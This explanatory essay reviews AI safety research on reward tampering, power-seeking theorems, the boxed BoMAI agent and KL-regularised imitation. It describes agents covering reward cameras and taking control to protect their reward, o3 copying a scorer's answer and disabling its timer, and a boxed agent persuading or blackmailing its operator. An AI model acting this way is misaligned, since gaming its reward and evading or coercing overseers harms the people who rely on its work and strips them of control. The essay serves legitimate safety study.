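Another response is to base the agent's utility on its model of the world instead of its percepts. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* calls this the natural way to avoid wireheading, which is an agent's interference with its own reward. An agent that cares about people's health can predict that a false report of good health would not improve anyone's health. The method requires an accurate model, but so does acting sensibly in general. The article's example is a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. It is harder to specify what the agent should care about within a model it has learned, which is the diamond problem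 again.

Ring and Orseau use the delusion box to show what an agent would do if it maximised its percepts and already knew how to fake them. They assume that the agent has explored enough to be confident that the box exists. They don't show that an agent would discover such a device, or that training would produce an agent that maximises its percepts.

### Two explanations of past reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, try to show how an agent would come to interfere with its reward. They imagine a box with a screen that shows how good the state of the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The box removes the problem of judging how good the world is, so any failure must have another cause.

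Two hypotheses explain every reward the agent has received. The distant hypothesis is that the reward is the number on the box, and the near hypothesis is that it is the number the camera records. They predict different rewards only if something comes between the box and the camera, such as a piece of paper with a 1 written on it. If the agent puts the paper there and receives a reward of 1, this confirms the near hypothesis, and the agent no longer needs to improve the world to be rewarded.

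Choosing rewards more carefully wouldn't prevent this, because the near hypothesis, that the camera determines the reward, is correct. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent can never separate the message from what it is about, since no observation can refute the hypothesis that the message itself mattered.

Whether the experiment is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the agent normally receives a reward of 0.6 per cycle, gives the near hypothesis a 1% chance, and would lose one cycle's reward if the paper didn't work. If the paper does work, the agent gains 0.4 in each of the N remaining cycles. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4N and the expected loss is 0.99 × 0.6, so the agent should try the paper only if N is at least 149.

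The argument has six assumptions, which Cohen restates in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about an unknown environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It does not start with a strong bias against the near hypothesis.
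4. An experiment to distinguish the two hypotheses is possible and costs little under either of them.
5. If nobody can conceive of a theoretical argument that something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in any game it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead to the experiment, and the last two suggest that people couldn't stop the agent from taking control of its reward. The agent would also have a reason to protect that control, for example from anyone who might remove the paper. Every extra precaution makes future reward slightly more certain and may use resources that people need. In an article on The Decoder, a technology news site, Cohen and Hutter write that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival. This last step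 is less secure than the earlier ones because it assumes the agent never decides that its reward is safe enough.

Cohen considers how each assumption might fail. An agent that has only ever played chess would probably have a strong bias against the near hypothesis, because "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a description of the Earth that includes a computer with a memory cell recording who has won. Cohen expects this protection to disappear in agents that do economically useful work, because they have to model the real world anyway. He gives a 25% chance that the third assumption fails for at least 35% of very advanced agents. Adding up every route to survival he can think of, he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at 39% or more. These numbers are his own judgements and do not follow from the proof behind the argument.

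### Does training produce an agent that wants reward?

AIXI maximises reward because Hutter wrote reward into its equation. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a trained network differs because developers use reward to change the network. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations came just before it, such as noticing rubbish and moving towards the bin. The robot may develop a tendency to tidy without any interest in the button.

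Even if such a robot later worked out that it could hold the button down, it might not want to. Similarly, a person can believe that heroin would feel wonderful and still refuse it, partly because they know it would change what they want. Turner claims only that we shouldn't expect trained systems to pursue reward by default, not that none ever will.

AIXI and trained systems also explore differently. AIXI can choose an action it has never tried because some of its hypotheses predict a high reward for it. Many common training methods adjust a network only in response to actions it has taken. Training therefore never rewards the robot for holding the button down unless it does so during training, but if it does so once by accident, training will make it more likely to do so again.

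Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without deliberately seeking reward. He imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, each one 50 times. To succeed, it must use the early rounds to find out where reward comes from and the later ones to collect it. He argues that an agent that had learned this strategy would at least consider it elsewhere and discover that it worked there too. He also rejects the comparison with people, because many human desires are innate rather than learned through reinforcement.

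The video game example is a good answer to the claim that trained systems will never form hypotheses about their reward. The rest of Cohen's reply is weaker. Covering the camera succeeds only by the standards of an agent that already measures success by reward. An agent that wants a tidy room could fully understand the near hypothesis, predict that covering the camera would leave the room untidy, and see no reason to do it. The first assumption is about what an agent can think of, but the argument also needs a premise about what the agent wants.

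In 2026, the commenter on the AIXI Labs announcement who prefers to model the problem as an assistance game raised a different objection, that reward is only a signal of what people want. On this view, agents like AIXI unsurprisingly ignore what the signal means, because the problem they solve never required it to mean anything. The commenter adds that people still learn what others want, even though they know their eyes and ears can deceive them.

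Cohen and colleagues discuss assistance games, but the commenter finds their version strange because the agent has an unlimited ability to learn while the person can send only crude signals. Their version also uses AIXI's way of ranking hypotheses, although AIXI is not a solution to an assistance game.

Cohen argues that a richer signal wouldn't help, because rewards, demonstrations and comparisons between actions all reach the agent through some physical device, and the agent has to consider that its goal may be to control that device. The commenter's comparison with people shows that an agent doesn't have to settle on this hypothesis. But Mindermann and Armstrong's result suggests that people reject it because of normative assumptions they share, which an assistance game would also need.

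### Evidence from reward hacking

Developers already see systems get high scores in ways nobody intended, which they call reward hacking. In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, described a task that required OpenAI's model o3 to write a faster program. In one run, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated and returned it as its own. It also disabled part of the code that measured the running time. METR asked o3 ten times whether this kind of behaviour was what the user intended, and it answered no every time.

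This case supports the prediction that capable systems will exploit the way people measure success. It also shows that a trained system may not learn the task its developers intended.

It is less clear why o3 behaved this way. Turner's account also predicts reward hacking wherever similar tricks have earned reward in training, and it explains o3's answers better. The agent in Cohen and colleagues' argument reaches the wrong conclusion about what people wanted, whereas o3 could state what the user wanted and did something else. The argument for catastrophe also requires an agent that tries to secure reward for the rest of its existence, which o3 did not do.

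A more informative test would give a trained system a way to raise its recorded reward that didn't help with its task and was unlike anything rewarded in training. AIXI would use this method as soon as it expected more total reward from using it than from not using it. A system with learned habits might leave it alone, even after correctly describing the method's effect.

The o3 case also counts against the commenter's confidence in current methods, which the commenter described as combining short tasks with a relatively secure reward channel. The model copied the scorer's answer and disabled its timer, which puts that security in doubt, although it did so in a test and not in training.

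### Do most goals lead to power?

Some arguments about dangerous agents don't depend on reward signals. Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with very different goals would tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues, proves a version of this claim. The agents in the paper differ from AIXI in already knowing how their environment works, but they too always find the best policy.

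The theorem works by counting. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and then choose among three others. Assigning the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four final states in every possible order gives 24 reward functions. Shutting down is best only in the 6 that give it the value 4. In the other 18, the agent does best by staying on. The theorem extends this reasoning to environments in which one choice leads to more options than another and the options are suitably interchangeable.

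Turner and a co-author later showed that the result doesn't require an optimal agent. In the example, an agent that always seeks the lowest value would also stay on in 18 cases out of 24. An agent that picks at random among final states worth at least 3 would shut down a quarter of the time on average. The result depends on two conditions. Changing the agent's target must be able to redirect its choice, and more targets must be reachable by staying on than by shutting down. A program that shuts down whatever its target is would not meet the first condition.

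The extension doesn't require unlimited computation, but it still requires choosing a way to count reward functions. Developers choose a reward function deliberately, not at random from a list of 24. If they reward a system for shutting down when someone asks, they have chosen one of the 6 cases, and the other 18 are irrelevant. To apply the theorem to a trained system, one would have to show that training produces different goals in roughly the proportions given by the theorem's count.

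Turner has since written that he sometimes fantasises about retracting the original paper, because it may mislead people into thinking that optimal policies are a practical guide to what reinforcement learning produces. He still endorsed the later extension, which he thought could be informative about trained systems if people used it properly. The two results therefore give reason for concern about agents whose goals nobody has controlled, but they don't give the probability that a particular training method will produce a power-seeking system.

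### An agent in a sealed room

Researchers have also used AIXI to look for safe designs. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter describe Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) as the first general algorithm they know of that eventually has no reason to seek power in the outside world. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), they call the incentive to gain arbitrary power a danger of reinforcement learning in general.

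BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. Its interaction with the operator is divided into episodes, and in each one it maximises only that episode's reward. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until the episode's rewards are final, so taking over the world would not increase the reward it maximises.

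The agent also needs a safe way to learn, so in some episodes a human mentor chooses all the actions. The probability of such an episode is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn from it, up to a maximum of 1. Since there is only a limited amount to learn, this probability approaches zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, because it makes the best possible use of its observations, but they don't prove this.

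The sealed room isn't enough by itself, because the agent might misidentify its reward. The operator's rewards are stored in the computer's memory. BoMAI could form the hypothesis that its true reward is whatever that memory contains later, and persuade the operator to start a process outside the room that would eventually alter it. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits the past as well as the correct one does. The same problem arises in choosing between the number on the box and the number that the camera sees.

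Cohen and colleagues deal with it by changing the prior. Each hypothesis has a limited amount of memory for calculating what happens during an episode, and unlimited memory for calculating what happens between episodes. A hypothesis with ℓ memory cells for the episode has a starting weight proportional to

$$\beta^{\ell},\qquad 0<\beta<1$$

With β = 0.01, each additional memory cell a hypothesis uses divides its prior probability by 100. A hypothesis in which the reward is the number the operator types can model the outside world as frozen until the episode ends. A hypothesis in which later tampering determines the reward has to compute events in the outside world before it can output the reward, which should take more memory.

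BoMAI plans with its single most probable hypothesis, whereas AIXI averages over all of them. Cohen and colleagues call a hypothesis benign if its rewards don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode have caused. They prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign hypotheses approaches 1. The proof requires several things:

- The true environment and the mentor's true policy must be among the possibilities BoMAI considers.
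- Any sufficiently accurate hypothesis that isn't benign must use more memory during episodes than the true one.
- No information may leave the room during an episode.
- Nobody may tamper with the computer.

The memory requirement is the least certain. Cohen and colleagues found that, among programs with above-median scores on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. They present this only as a sign that the assumption can be tested. It doesn't show that a false idea about reward must take more memory than the true one.

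The theorem also applies only in the limit. Nobody knows how small β has to be, and a smaller β can slow learning down. If the true hypothesis needs 20 more cells than a crude false one and β = 0.01, the memory penalty alone makes the false one 10⁴⁰ times more likely at the start, and the agent needs about 133 bits of evidence to overcome this. Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument about the period before BoMAI becomes unambitious. They expect it to learn that an open door means no more reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

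The theorem also doesn't make BoMAI honest. An agent rewarded for convincing answers has no reason to prefer correct ones if the operator can't tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable, because people can discover a bad answer and try again. They also discuss blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward. The operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room, but only if they stay calm.

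Today's training, like BoMAI, uses short episodes. In the earlier camera example, an agent with ten cycles left had no reason to try the paper, and the same reasoning applies to any agent that counts reward only within a short task. But many current agents search the web or run programs during a task, so outside power could help them before the task ends. BoMAI's proof therefore doesn't cover these systems. Cohen thinks a suitable room could be built, but he expects few developers to build one unless the law requires it.

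### Staying close to a human

A less restrictive approach lets an agent seek reward but limits how far it can depart from what a trusted person would do. Developers often do something similar with language models, first training a model to predict human text, then using reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the original predictions. Cohen suggested in his essay that this could accidentally make his second assumption false for some advanced agents, because an agent that mostly imitates people may not carry out the experiments that a pure reward maximiser would.

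In 2024, Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell gave a reason to doubt this in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected logarithm of how much more probable the agent's behaviour is under its new policy than under the old one. If the old policy were the trusted person's own, a small divergence would be a strong guarantee, because anything the person would never do would have a probability of zero and the penalty for doing it would be infinite.

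In practice, the old policy is only a prediction of what the person would do. A Bayesian imitator, which averages over many hypotheses about the person as Solomonoff's predictor averages over programs, can't rule out much in a situation it has never seen. Suppose something unprecedented happens, and the imitator assigns a probability of 1/1,000 to the hypothesis that the person will now follow some simple rule forever. An agent that adopts this rule incurs a total penalty of at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The penalty does not keep growing, because each action that follows the rule raises the probability the imitator assigns to that hypothesis. Over 10,000 actions, the penalty averages at most about 0.001 bits per action.

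The agent may therefore incur only a small penalty for adopting a simple rule that earns a high reward, even if the real person would never follow that rule. The agent may also be able to cause an unprecedented event itself. More training data reduces the problem only slowly, because some simple event will always be new. This result carries over to trained systems more readily than most results about AIXI, because developers actually use this kind of penalty. It still assumes that the network's predictions resemble a Bayesian imitator's in unfamiliar situations, where Li and Teng found that a good average score is least informative.

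Cohen and his co-authors also tested the idea on a language model. The model played a teacher talking to a student. Reinforcement learning rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive, while a KL penalty kept it near its original predictions. They concluded that their formal results were plausibly relevant in practice, but that current systems were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. The experiment therefore modestly supports the mechanism but provides no evidence of how dangerous it would become.

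"RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" proposes replacing the principle in its title with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Instead of averaging over hypotheses about the person, the imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of the leading hypotheses gives it. Suppose one hypothesis gives an action a 90% chance and another gives it none. An imitator that averages the two equally would give the action a 45% chance, while the cautious imitator would not allow it at all. When the hypotheses disagree too much to leave a choice, the agent asks the person for help. Like BoMAI and the mentor-guided agent of Ebtekar and Cohen, it relies for safety on someone who already knows what to do, and it needs that person most often when the situation is new.

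AIXI Labs plans to bring Cohen's cautious variants of AIXI closer to ideal corrigibility, meaning that an agent accepts correction and doesn't interfere with it, while also developing practical versions. The group says this will require new machine learning research, and that success seems plausible only if alignment turns out to be easy and superintelligence takes somewhat longer to arrive. Even if neither is true, it expects prototypes to help find failures in its safeguards that the theory did not predict.
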